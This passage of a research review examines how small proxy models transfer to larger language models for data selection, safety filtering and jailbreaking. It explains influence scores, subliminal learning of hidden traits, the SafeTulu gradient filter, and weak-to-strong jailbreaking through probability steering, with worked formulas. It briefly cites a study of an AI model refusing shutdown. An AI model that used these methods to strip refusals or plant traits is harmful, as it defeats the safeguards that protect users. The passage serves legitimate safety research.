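Some of the error is unrelated to the proxy's size. Khaddaj and colleagues used influence scores to predict how an image classifier's loss would change with its training data. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, the predictions reached only 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect when the scores came from the full-sized network, and 0.19 when they came from networks up to 1,000 times smaller. Using the large network itself would therefore have improved the predictions only slightly.

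Experiments with fine-tuning data suggest that a proxy's family can matter more than its size. *SPICE* (2026) used proxies with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters to choose data for models of about 70 billion parameters from the same family. The large models did at least as well after training on the chosen subset as after LoRA training on all the data. But when Llama-2-7B chose data for Qwen2-7B, a model of the same size from another family, the results were worse than when Qwen2-7B chose its own.

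Other studies complicate that rule. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) tried a range of proxy models for a gradient-based method and found that not all performed well, and that their performance had no clear link to the amount of text used to pretrain them. Examples chosen with Llama 3.2 3B gave better results on three of five tasks than examples chosen with the larger but older Llama-2-7B. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) ranked examples with a 1-billion-parameter model and rewrote the selected ones before training three other models. Using the small model's ranking changed the outcome more than using the target model's own ranking in some cases and less in others, depending on the model and the stage of training.

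*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) comes closest to the safety question. It scored training examples by their influence on emergent misalignment, then compared removing the most influential fifth with removing the least influential fifth. Scores from other models kept much of their predictive value, though the target model's own scores generally worked best. Scores sometimes transferred better in one direction between two models than in the other. Larger source models were not reliably better, so an attacker can't tell from size alone whether a proxy will suit a target.

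### How training settings can reverse a ranking

A proxy can also mislead because of how its user trains it. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125M model on each of two versions of a large web dataset, the original and one with stricter removal of duplicates. The original version was better at one common learning rate, but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one.

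Their explanation extends the influence formula given earlier. For one training step on example z, the change in the loss on a test example z′ is approximately

−η g(z) · g(z′) + (η² / 2) g(z)ᵀ H g(z)

The first term is the familiar inner product. In the second, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the test loss, which describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. This term grows with the square of the learning rate η, so it matters little for tiny steps but can dominate for large ones.

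Suppose example A has an inner product of 4 with the test gradient and a curvature value, gᵀHg, of 500. Example B has an inner product of 3 and a curvature value of 100. At a learning rate of 0.001, A changes the loss by −0.004 + 0.00025 = −0.00375 and B by −0.003 + 0.00005 = −0.00295, so A is more useful. At a learning rate of 0.01, A changes the loss by −0.04 + 0.025 = −0.015 and B by −0.03 + 0.005 = −0.025, so B is more useful.

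They propose training the proxy at a very low learning rate, where the first term determines the ranking. They tested this on 23 pretraining datasets, with models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. At a standard learning rate, the 125M proxy's ranking of the datasets differed greatly from that of a 1B model whose settings had been tuned separately for each dataset. At a very low rate, the rank correlation between the two exceeded 0.95.

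This partly helps an attacker, since influence scores like those of He and colleagues already use only the first term. But fine-tuning the large model may involve steps big enough for curvature to matter, particularly if the attacker picks aggressive settings to do more damage. The scores could then be misleading even for the model used to compute them. The 0.95 correlation is between rankings of whole datasets by loss after training, so it may not hold for single examples or for behaviour such as refusing. On reasoning tests, *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found that smaller models gave noisier results, which occasionally pointed in the wrong direction.

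### What influences a model as it grows

An older study gives a reason to expect disagreement over single examples. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, searched pretraining text for the passages that had most influenced particular answers, in models of 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Their version of influence corrects the inner product for curvature:

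influence of z on z′ ≈ g(z′)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

G approximates the curvature of the training loss, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. Dividing by curvature gives less weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. In an 810M model, scores corrected this way matched a more direct calculation of an example's effect more closely than plain inner products did. The passages that plain inner products ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the answer under study.

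In one case, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the 810M model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this answer. One of them concerned the authority of bishops in colonial America. For the 52B model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a computer is reluctant to part with its crew, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Both passages share a theme with the answer but few of its words.

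The same difference appeared with an arithmetic problem about selling hair clips. A legal text about clips on a lift cable influenced the 810M model, while worked mathematics influenced the 52B model. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, the influential passages often contained the needed information for models of every size.

If this pattern held for refusals, a very small proxy might pick examples that share words with harmful requests, while a large target responded to something more abstract. The format effects that He and colleagues found would be less of a problem, since even a small model can detect that an answer opens with a number. But Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions only to pretrained models, and their smallest model was far smaller than the 7B proxies used in the attacks. Li, Zhao and colleagues later found in *Do Influence Functions Work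 on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

### Why refusal may be a favourable case

General ability varies greatly with size, but developers train both small and large chat models to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues, who retested He and colleagues' Alpaca list in *Safety Offset Learning*, give an account of benign fine-tuning in which this similarity matters. They describe a training example by the change in behavior it requires, from what the aligned model would do with the request to what the example answer does.

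Harmful fine-tuning trains a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A harmless example can cause the same shift if the model would wrongly refuse the request, perhaps because its wording sounds dangerous. The model becomes less safe if this shift spreads to harmful requests that were not in the training data.

Wang and colleagues found that training a model to answer certain requests makes it less inclined to refuse in general only under two conditions. The model must initially refuse many of the training examples, so that the training shifts its behaviour substantially. The training requests must also lack a shortcut, a superficial feature that lets the model learn when to answer without becoming less inclined to refuse in general.

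They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless datasets that had the same answers. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 91 per cent of the requests in one dataset and 94 per cent in another, so both required a large shift, but only the second allowed a shortcut. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0.69 for the first dataset and 0.05 for the second. Neither a large shift nor the absence of a shortcut was enough alone. The success rate was 0.17 for a dataset that the model had initially refused entirely but that allowed a shortcut, and 0.11 for one without a shortcut, where the model had initially refused only 33 per cent of the requests.

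Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the large differences are reliable. The researchers scored answers by keywords, but the flaws of that method are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference between two versions of the same model.

The account does not fully explain the attacks described earlier. An aligned model would have no reason to refuse most of He and colleagues' selected examples, such as tips on saving money. Training on them might still make a model less likely to open with a refusal, but this effect is weaker and less direct than the one Wang and colleagues measured. That may help explain why the old list had so little effect on the newer models in their retest.

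This account may also explain transfer between model sizes, though that is an inference. If a small and a large model both refuse the same harmless request, training on a helpful answer should push both towards complying. To identify such an example, the proxy would need a similar tendency to refuse, but not the large model's knowledge or reasoning. This would fit the result described earlier, in which Qwen3-8B's scores predicted damage to models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues generated their main dataset separately for each target model, so they did not test whether examples made for one model would work on another.

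Training examples that affect a small model may not affect a larger one in the same way. Models differ in which harmless requests they refuse, and an example that a cautious proxy refuses may require no change in a larger model that already answers it. A larger model might also find a shortcut that the proxy missed. One could test this by recording how often each model refuses the same harmless examples before training, then checking whether training on the examples that both refuse does the most damage to both.

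### Hidden traits and models with a common origin

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, an effect of training data that can fail to transfer between models. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that was not a number. When they fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same base model on the sequences, it often named that animal as its favourite. They found no such effect when the teacher and student had started from different random parameters.

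They also gave a theoretical reason for this: if teacher and student start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions a training step on the teacher's output moves the student in the teacher's direction, whatever the output is about. This argument does not apply to a student that starts from different parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which the numbers carry traces of internal directions that are largely specific to one model.

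Newer experiments show that transfer does not strictly require teacher and student to have a common origin, but having one makes a great difference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small pretrained models from the Pythia and OLMo families. A student was counted as a clear case of transfer if it gave the animal's name a higher probability than every control student did. The table shows how common such students were and the median rise in probability among them, in percentage points.

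| Teacher and student | Clear cases | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row had far more clear cases than chance would produce. But even a modest difference in size cut the median rise from 35.3 points to 1.9. If selected benign data worked mainly through such model-specific traces, a 7B proxy would be of little use against a 70B target.

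The fine-tuning method also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected this by choosing a suitable learning rate for each rank, and found that the effect weakened steadily as the rank increased. After training on the same 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time.

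Full fine-tuning could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data. Penalties that keep the parameters close to their starting values strengthened the effect in high-rank LoRA students, so restricting how the model can change seems to cause the effect, rather than LoRA itself. This resembles Drake and Eberstadt's explanation of why LoRA made the side effects of insecure code worse.

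Transfer across models is much stronger when the data are ordinary text. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) selected existing data instead of generating new data. Each item was a request with a preferred and a rejected answer. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo model scored each item by how much an instruction to behave badly increased the model's preference for the preferred answer. The researchers kept 25,000 of 740,000 items, once to encourage flattery and once to encourage malicious behaviour.

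They then trained five models on each selection, including unrelated Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. Models trained on the selected data showed the intended trait more strongly than untouched models or models trained on a random subset. This resembles the attack on refusals, because a small model picks existing examples that look unrelated to the behaviour they cause, and those examples affect models several times larger. But here the target models learned from comparisons between answers, and the researchers measured flattery and malice instead of compliance with harmful requests.

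The difference from the number sequences may come from what the text contains. In a related experiment, a teacher with a hidden preference answered ordinary instructions, and the preference passed to unrelated models even after filters had removed every explicit reference to it. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers, which human readers and language models could often identify. A different model can learn from these traces because they are part of the text's meaning.

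A proxy's choices should carry over to larger models to the extent that it ranks examples by features of the text itself, such as the numbered lists in He and colleagues' selection. Any part of the ranking that depends on peculiarities of the proxy's own parameters probably won't carry over.

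## A 0.6-billion-parameter model that filters training data for larger ones

Developers can use a small model to rank training examples by how damaging they are and delete the worst before training, while attackers use the same kind of ranking to choose which examples to keep. *Follow the Gradient*, by researchers at the data company DatologyAI, tested the developers' use in October 2026, with Qwen 3 0.6B cleaning a dataset for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

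The dataset was Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 requests and answers, nearly twenty times the size of Alpaca. It covers chat, mathematics, code and science, and includes refusals of harmful requests. The researchers took 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, another public collection, as references. They used the small model to compute a gradient for every example in both sets. They then deleted a fifth of Tulu 3, the examples whose gradients most resembled those of the unsafe answers, and called the remainder SafeTulu.

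A filter does not need as accurate a ranking as an attack does. In the statistical model used earlier, with a correlation of 0.5 between the small and large models' scores, only about 11 of an attacker's 100 examples were also in the large model's top 100. When the same small model picks out a fifth of the dataset, about 44 per cent of its picks fall in the large model's top fifth, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The developer loses some useful training data when the filter deletes examples by mistake, but this matters little unless those examples were helping to keep the model safe.

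### Fitting a gradient into 64 numbers

A full gradient for Qwen 3 0.6B has about 600 million entries. At two bytes per entry, storing one for every example in Tulu 3 would take over a million gigabytes, so the researchers compressed the gradients as they computed them.

For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two lists: the inputs to the matrix, and the rates at which the loss would change with each of its outputs. The method replaces each list with 32 random mixtures of its entries, which on average preserves inner products. Added up over all the tokens, the matrix's gradient becomes a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. The method then approximates the grid by the product of two lists, u and v, with 32 numbers each, so that only 64 numbers per matrix remain. For a training example (u, v) and an unsafe answer (u′, v′), the similarity is

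(u · u′) × (v · v′)

added up over the matrices. Suppose u = (1, 2), v = (3, 1), u′ = (2, 0) and v′ = (1, 1). The two inner products are 2 and 4, so the similarity is 8. Writing out both grids, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results also gives 8, but with 1,024 entries per grid the short form is much cheaper.

The researchers saved more time by computing gradients only for the network's last four blocks of layers. The calculation runs backwards from the output, so it can stop after those four. In a trial on mathematics problems, four blocks worked clearly better than two and nearly as well as six or eight. The researchers also tried a smaller scoring model in that trial but rejected it because it lost too much quality, so a proxy can be too small even for this method.

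Scoring Tulu 3 took an hour and one minute on eight H100 GPUs. At the $3.33 per GPU-hour used earlier, that costs about $27.

The method omits the curvature correction that Grosse and colleagues used. The researchers argue that a filter needs only the order of the examples, not the size of their effects. This doesn't fully justify the omission, because the correction also changes the order, so the choice has to be judged by the training results.

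The method also differs from He and colleagues' gradient ranking. It uses the whole example instead of the opening tokens of the answer, and it does not subtract safe references. He and colleagues' ranking predicted damage poorly without that subtraction. The DatologyAI researchers may have partly offset this weakness by comparing each training example with the nearest cluster of unsafe answers instead of one overall average.

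### Attack success after filtering

The researchers fine-tuned four models on the full dataset and on SafeTulu. For comparison, they removed a fifth of Tulu 3 in three other ways: at random, by how unsafe a judge model (Qwen 3 8B) rated each text, and by He and colleagues' gradient ranking with harmful and safe references.

They tested the resulting models with GCG, an attack that uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. These rates measure resistance to a deliberate attack, so they are not comparable with the earlier success rates for plain requests.

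| Trained model | Full data | Random removal | Judge model | He and colleagues' ranking | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22 per cent is relative. It refers to Qwen, where the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points from 47.7 per cent. The rates for the two 1B models fell by 7.7 and 7.0 points, or 20 and 14 per cent in relative terms.

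For Llama 3.1 8B the relative fall was larger, at 40 per cent, but the initial rate was low, so the fall was only 4.7 points. Random removal accounts for 2.0 of those points. SafeTulu's result was 1.7 points better than the judge model's, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference. The evidence that a 0.6B model can filter data for a model thirteen times its size is therefore weaker than the evidence for the models closer to it in size.

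A second attack, ActorBreaker, gives some support. It opens a conversation with innocent questions and leads step by step to the harmful request. It succeeded 41.7 per cent of the time against Llama 3.1 8B trained on the full data and 37.7 per cent against the same model trained on SafeTulu, so the SafeTulu model was still vulnerable despite its low GCG rate. On the three smaller models, SafeTulu lowered the rate by 3.0 to 6.7 points. It had the lowest rate on all four models, 2.0 to 3.6 points below the next best method. These margins are small, but SafeTulu came first in all eight comparisons across the two attacks, which is unlikely to be luck.

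The models did not become safer simply by refusing more requests. After training on the filtered data, Llama 3.1 8B refused 66.5 per cent of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke such refusals, compared with 68.6 per cent after training on the full data. Its scores in mathematics, coding and medicine barely changed, and the smaller models also mostly kept their abilities.

The results do not include attack success rates for the models before they trained on Tulu 3, so it is unclear how much of the damage from that training the filter prevented. The researchers also did not filter the data with the 8B model's own gradients, which would have shown how much accuracy was lost by using the small scorer.

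### How much to remove, and what goes

The researchers varied the share of data they removed for Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows GCG success rates in per cent.

| Share removed | Judge model | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| 10% | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 39.0 |

Both filters helped up to a point and then made results worse, presumably because they began to delete examples that support safety. The judge did best at 10 per cent, but the main comparison uses 20 per cent. With each filter at its best setting, the gap between them is 4.7 points instead of 8.7.

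The judge's grading scale may also have limited its performance. It gave whole-number grades from 0 to 5, and the researchers broke ties at random. It removed between 15.4 and 15.7 per cent of each of several unrelated subsets, including mathematics, code and tables. The researchers take these even rates as a sign that a judge responds only to surface content. A simpler explanation is that the judge gave most of Tulu 3 the same grade, and random tie-breaking filled the rest of the removal quota. The rates are consistent with the judge singling out about 5 per cent of the data, in which case nearly three-quarters of what it removed was a random sample.

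A judge with a finer scale can do better. In their experiments with parameter-based risk scores, Wang and colleagues also ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which grades the safety of a text with a continuous number. Models trained on its riskiest group had attack success rates 43.8 points higher, on average, than models trained on its safest group, compared with a gap of 49.9 points for the parameter-based scores. The reward model ordered the groups in between poorly, but much of an example's risk can evidently be judged from its text alone.

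The gradient filter was more selective than the judge. It removed 7.9 per cent of one mathematics subset and 19.4 per cent of another. In the first, it removed answers containing a Python error message at 1.7 times the average rate. In a different subset, it removed requests to write a short Python function at 1.7 times the average rate. It removed calculus problems at half the average rate. The researchers suggest that short, direct tasks strengthen a general habit of complying, but they call these patterns suggestive and did not test them by training models on each type of example.

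The filter also removed many refusals. Two subsets of Tulu 3, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, teach models how to handle harmful requests. The filter deleted 39.4 per cent of the first and 41.0 per cent of the second, about twice its overall rate. One of the deleted examples in the paper is a one-line refusal. The judge, which saw the request as well as the answer, deleted similar shares.

He and colleagues used safe references to try to prevent this kind of mistake, since a refusal is about the same subject as the unsafe answer to the same request. SafeTulu still made models safer, but the lost refusals may help explain why removing 40 per cent backfired. An obvious next test would be a version of the filter that keeps all refusals.

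### Harm that emerges from insecure code

The same paper contains evidence that gradient scores do not always carry over from one model to another. The evidence concerns emergent misalignment, which Drake and Eberstadt studied as a side effect of training on insecure code. The paper used two models that others had already trained on insecure code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Its researchers asked the models questions unrelated to code and kept the clearly harmful answers. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how closely each one's gradient resembled those of the harmful answers.

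The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every insecure example scores higher than every secure one. The second column of the table shows the results when each model scored the code against its own harmful answers, and the third shows the results when it used the other model's answers.

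| Scoring model | Own harmful answers | Other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.604 | 0.247 |

Mistral did only slightly worse with Qwen's answers, but Qwen's ranking reversed when it used Mistral's. A value of 0.247 means that the secure example scored higher in about three out of four pairs. A filter built on these scores would have deleted mostly secure code, and a developer with unlabelled data could not have noticed.

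The signal also depended on the two models having already been trained on insecure code. For the versions from before that training, the values against their own family's harmful answers were 0.431 for Mistral and 0.552 for Qwen, both close to chance. This seriously limits the signal's use as a filter, because a developer wants to find the bad examples before training on them.

Larger scoring models were only somewhat better. Across five unmodified Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.549 at 3 billion, 0.573 at 7 billion and 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. There is only one figure per size and all are low, so the drop at 32 billion may mean little. The 0.5B model, about as large as the one behind SafeTulu, could not tell insecure code from secure code.

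The researchers think a 0.6B model worked for SafeTulu because the two tasks differ in kind. The link between flawed code and, say, malicious advice is indirect, and probably depends on the particular model and its earlier training. The link between ordinary compliant answers and unsafe ones is more general, so different models are more likely to share it. Evidence from subliminal learning supports this explanation.

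The explanation is plausible but untested, since the two experiments differ in their models, data and measures as well as in the kind of harm. The insecure-code test also replaced the harmful answers but kept the same scoring model, and nobody then trained another model on the filtered code. The test is a warning about how gradients behave across models, but it did not directly examine a small model filtering data for a large one.

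### Other filters and the models that do the scoring

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for every training example instead of computing a score once. In the full version, one copy of a model trains on the weighted data and a set of safe answers, while a second trains on the weighted data alone. If the first copy has a higher loss on an example than the second, the example conflicts with the safe answers and its weight falls. The main experiments leave out the second copy to save memory.

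The model that scores the data can differ from the one trained on it. Shen and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) to choose data for Merlinite-7B. About a fifth of the dataset came from a collection of potentially harmful conversations, so the selection was partly a search for harmful content. They measured safety by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of a model trained on the full dataset. A rate of 50 per cent means no difference, and the table shows the gain above 50 per cent in percentage points.

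| Who chose the data | Keeping 80% | Keeping 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 19.1 | 14.2 |
| Random choice | 5.0 | 15.2 |

The small models' choices helped when the filter kept most of the data, but random choice did just as well when it kept only a fifth. Learning the weights also took a long time, 14 hours with Pythia and 20 with Phi-3, compared with 16 hours to fine-tune Merlinite-7B on the whole dataset. When Llama-2-7b-Chat was trained on entirely benign data, the method gained only 1.5 points on average over three tests, compared with 0.8 for random removal.

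*DataShield* scores training examples without using gradients or learned weights. It finds the direction in a model's hidden states that separates complying answers from refusals, then measures how far each example's answer lies along that direction compared with the model's state at the end of the request. The model that scores the data is also the one that will be trained, and the paper reports no test in which one model scores data for another.

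Training Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate on a set of direct harmful requests from 11.0 to 61.8 per cent. Removing the riskiest fifth of the examples before training lowered the rate to 32.5 per cent with *DataShield*, 42.5 with SEAL and 52.0 with He and colleagues' gradient ranking. For Llama-3-8B trained on Dolly, *DataShield* reduced it only from 79.0 to 60.0 per cent, so removing a fifth of the data can leave most of the damage in place.

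Methods that read hidden states weaken the case for a small scorer. On one GPU, *DataShield* ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples in half an hour with an 8B model. The layer-based filter that Li, Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 took about ten minutes. At that speed, ranking as many examples as Tulu 3 contains would take about 16 GPU-hours, only twice what the DatologyAI researchers needed with a 0.6B model. The comparison is rough because the GPUs and example lengths differ, but it is often practical for a developer who has the target model's weights to score the data with the target itself.

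Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that a scorer can be smaller than the trained model, because their scores from an 8B model predicted damage to 14B and 32B models. The scores also remained predictive when the training method changed. Wang and colleagues computed scores from LoRA gradients on Qwen3-8B, then applied full fine-tuning to the same model. The attack success rate fell steadily from 10.7 per cent for the riskiest group of examples to 2.6 per cent for the safest. However, they never tested the scores as a filter by deleting the riskiest examples and training on everything else.

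In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove single tokens instead of whole examples. They fine-tune one copy of a model on harmful data and another on useful data. Each token's score is its loss under the useful copy minus its loss under the harmful copy. If the harmful copy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the useful copy gives it 0.1, the score is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61, which marks the token as risky. Training then ignores the 10% of tokens with the highest scores, so the model can still learn from the rest of each example.

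Both scoring copies normally come from the model that will be trained. The only transfer test went from large to small, with Llama-3-8B choosing the training tokens for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. On harmful requests, GPT-4o preferred the answers of the 8B model trained on filtered data to those of an unfiltered one 87.5 per cent of the time. For the 1B and 3B models the figures were 69.9 and 66.9 per cent, so the selection still helped, but much less. The smaller models also had to tokenize text the same way as the larger one, which would limit a small scorer to targets that share its vocabulary.

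Quality filters are no substitute for any of these. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* that such filters discard many openly harmful examples but keep well-written, harmless-looking ones that still weaken a model's refusals.

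## Small models that steer word choice or write prompts

A small model can also guide an attack without changing the target's parameters, though research on two such attacks reached opposite results. Two 7-billion-parameter models could override the refusals of a model ten times their size by adjusting its probabilities for each token. But attackers less capable than their targets mostly failed when they had to talk the target into complying.

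### Shifting a large model's probabilities

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, combined three models. (They are a different group from the one that planted backdoors with the help of BERT.) The first model was the large aligned target, the second a small aligned model, and the third a copy of the small model that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The attack replaces the target's probability for each possible next token y with

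p_target(y) × (p_unsafe(y) / p_safe(y))^α

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the push. The three models repeat the calculation for every token of the answer.

Suppose an answer can open only with a refusal or with compliance. The target gives compliance a probability of 0.02, the small aligned model gives it 0.1, and the small unsafe model gives it 0.9. With α at 1, compliance gets 0.02 × (0.9 / 0.1) = 0.18 and refusal gets 0.98 × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.109. When these are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of compliance is 0.62. With α at 1.5, it is 0.94.

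Once the answer is under way, the two small models mostly give the next token similar probabilities, so the ratio is close to 1 and the target's own probabilities barely change. Zhao and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b-Chat with its unsafe copy on harmful questions. The two models' probabilities differed most at the first few tokens and converged as the answer grew longer, as expected if refusal is shallow. But the guide contributes more than an agreeable opening. When earlier researchers forced Llama 2 to begin its answers with one, the attack succeeded only 33 per cent of the time.

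The table shows success rates on AdvBench, in per cent, with 7B models as guides.

| Target model | Before | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 1.3 | 99.4 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 0.2 | 99.2 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7 | 99.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1 | 100.0 |

On a second set of 100 malicious requests, the attack succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time on all five models. The results for the two Llama models are the main evidence that the attack works, because the models in the last three rows already answered most of the requests without it.

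The rates come from a keyword count, which tends to overstate them, but GPT-4's grades for a sample of the answers support the same conclusion. On AdvBench, Llama-2-70b-Chat guided by the small unsafe model averaged 4.07 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.47 for the small model alone.

The guide can be very small. A pair of 1.3-billion-parameter models, with 3.7 per cent as many parameters in total as the target, still achieved a 74.0 per cent attack success rate on Llama-2-70b-Chat. The kind of guide mattered more than its size. When Zhao and colleagues used a pretrained Llama 2 model as the unsafe guide, without fine-tuning it on harmful answers, the rate on the 70B model was only 35.7 per cent. Such a model has no tendency to refuse, but no strong tendency to open with an answer either, so it probably differs less from its aligned counterpart at the tokens that determine whether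 a response begins with a refusal or an answer.

The attacker needs the target's probabilities at every step and has to control which token comes next. The models must also share a vocabulary, or the attacker has to match up their tokens. In practice, the target therefore needs to have open weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the attack could extend to closed services that reveal some of their probabilities, but they did not test this.

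Anyone who has the target's weights could also fine-tune it. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned a 70B model on one GPU for under $200, which weakens the case for steering, since that case rests partly on the cost of fine-tuning a model that size. Steering avoids the training run but adds about 20 per cent to the computation for each answer when two 7B models guide a 70B one.

As a defence, Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b-Chat to make harmful answers less probable. Their introduction reports a 20 per cent reduction in attack success, but that figure matches the results for attacks that vary how the model samples its tokens. The reduction against steering was only 5 to 10 per cent.

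### Newer targets

The attack also worked on Llama-3-70B, where an 8B guide succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on the set of 100 requests. Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, tried the original method on two later models. It broke Llama-3.3-70B with an 8B guide, but with a 20B guide it succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025 with more elaborate safety training.

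The formula suggests one reason. In the example above, the small models multiply the odds of compliance by 81, whatever the target's original odds. If the target had only a one in 100,000 chance of complying, the attack would raise it to about one in 1,200, and the target would still almost always refuse.

Lu and colleagues give a different reason: the ratio is unreliable when the small models' probabilities are tiny. If the small aligned model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 when 0.0002 would be right, the error doubles that token's weight in the result. They therefore multiply by the ratio only where this lowers a token's probability, and add a correction where the probability should rise. With this rule, gpt-oss-120b complied as often as its unaligned 20B guide. Neither paper tests a model released in 2026, so it is unknown how the newest open models would fare.

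They also explain why a difference between two small models should be useful on a large one. They treat the small aligned model as a forecast of how the target will behave, and the small unaligned model as an estimate of how the target would have behaved before safety training. The difference between the two then estimates what safety training changed. They prove that correcting for this difference brings the target closer, on average, to its earlier behaviour, provided that the forecast is right on average and the unaligned model's probabilities are accurate. Both conditions are idealised, as they acknowledge, but they show that the benefit shrinks gradually as the conditions fail.

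In a test with mathematics problems, a small guide model got a larger target to answer, and the target then used most of its own skill. The target was a version of Llama-3.1-70B that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics problems, and the guide was an ordinary 8B model. On competition problems of medium difficulty, the guide alone solved 37 per cent, the steered target 55 per cent, and the 70B model before its refusal training 52 per cent. On the hardest problems, the figures were 10, 19 and 22 per cent. This is firmer evidence than a judge's grades because the answers are either right or wrong, although a refusal to do mathematics may be easier to remove than one from a developer's full safety training.

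### Persuading a more capable model

An attacker who can only send text has to find wording that the target will accept. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how well language models find such wording, using 22 attacker models and 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In three of their four methods, the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge grades the answer, and the attacker uses the grade to improve the prompt. In the fourth, the attacker sends a series of independent prompts.

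Aligned models usually refuse to do this, so the researchers first used LoRA to remove the attackers' refusals. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of models, the analysis uses the method that worked best.

Capability here means the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from physics to law. The gap between attacker and target is

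gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 counts for more than one from 0.50 to 0.55. The median curve across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The table works out four cases. Among the attackers, Llama-2-7b-Chat scored 0.20, Llama-3.1-8B 0.40 and Qwen2.5-32B 0.60.

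| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.81 | 10% |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | −1.79 | 2% |

So Llama-2-7b-Chat, the proxy that chose damaging data for a 70B model, would be nearly useless as a persuader against a target with a score of 0.60. The success rate declines steeply as the attacker gets weaker relative to the target, but it does not drop suddenly where the two are equal. An equally capable attacker fails more often than not, and a slightly weaker one still succeeds sometimes.

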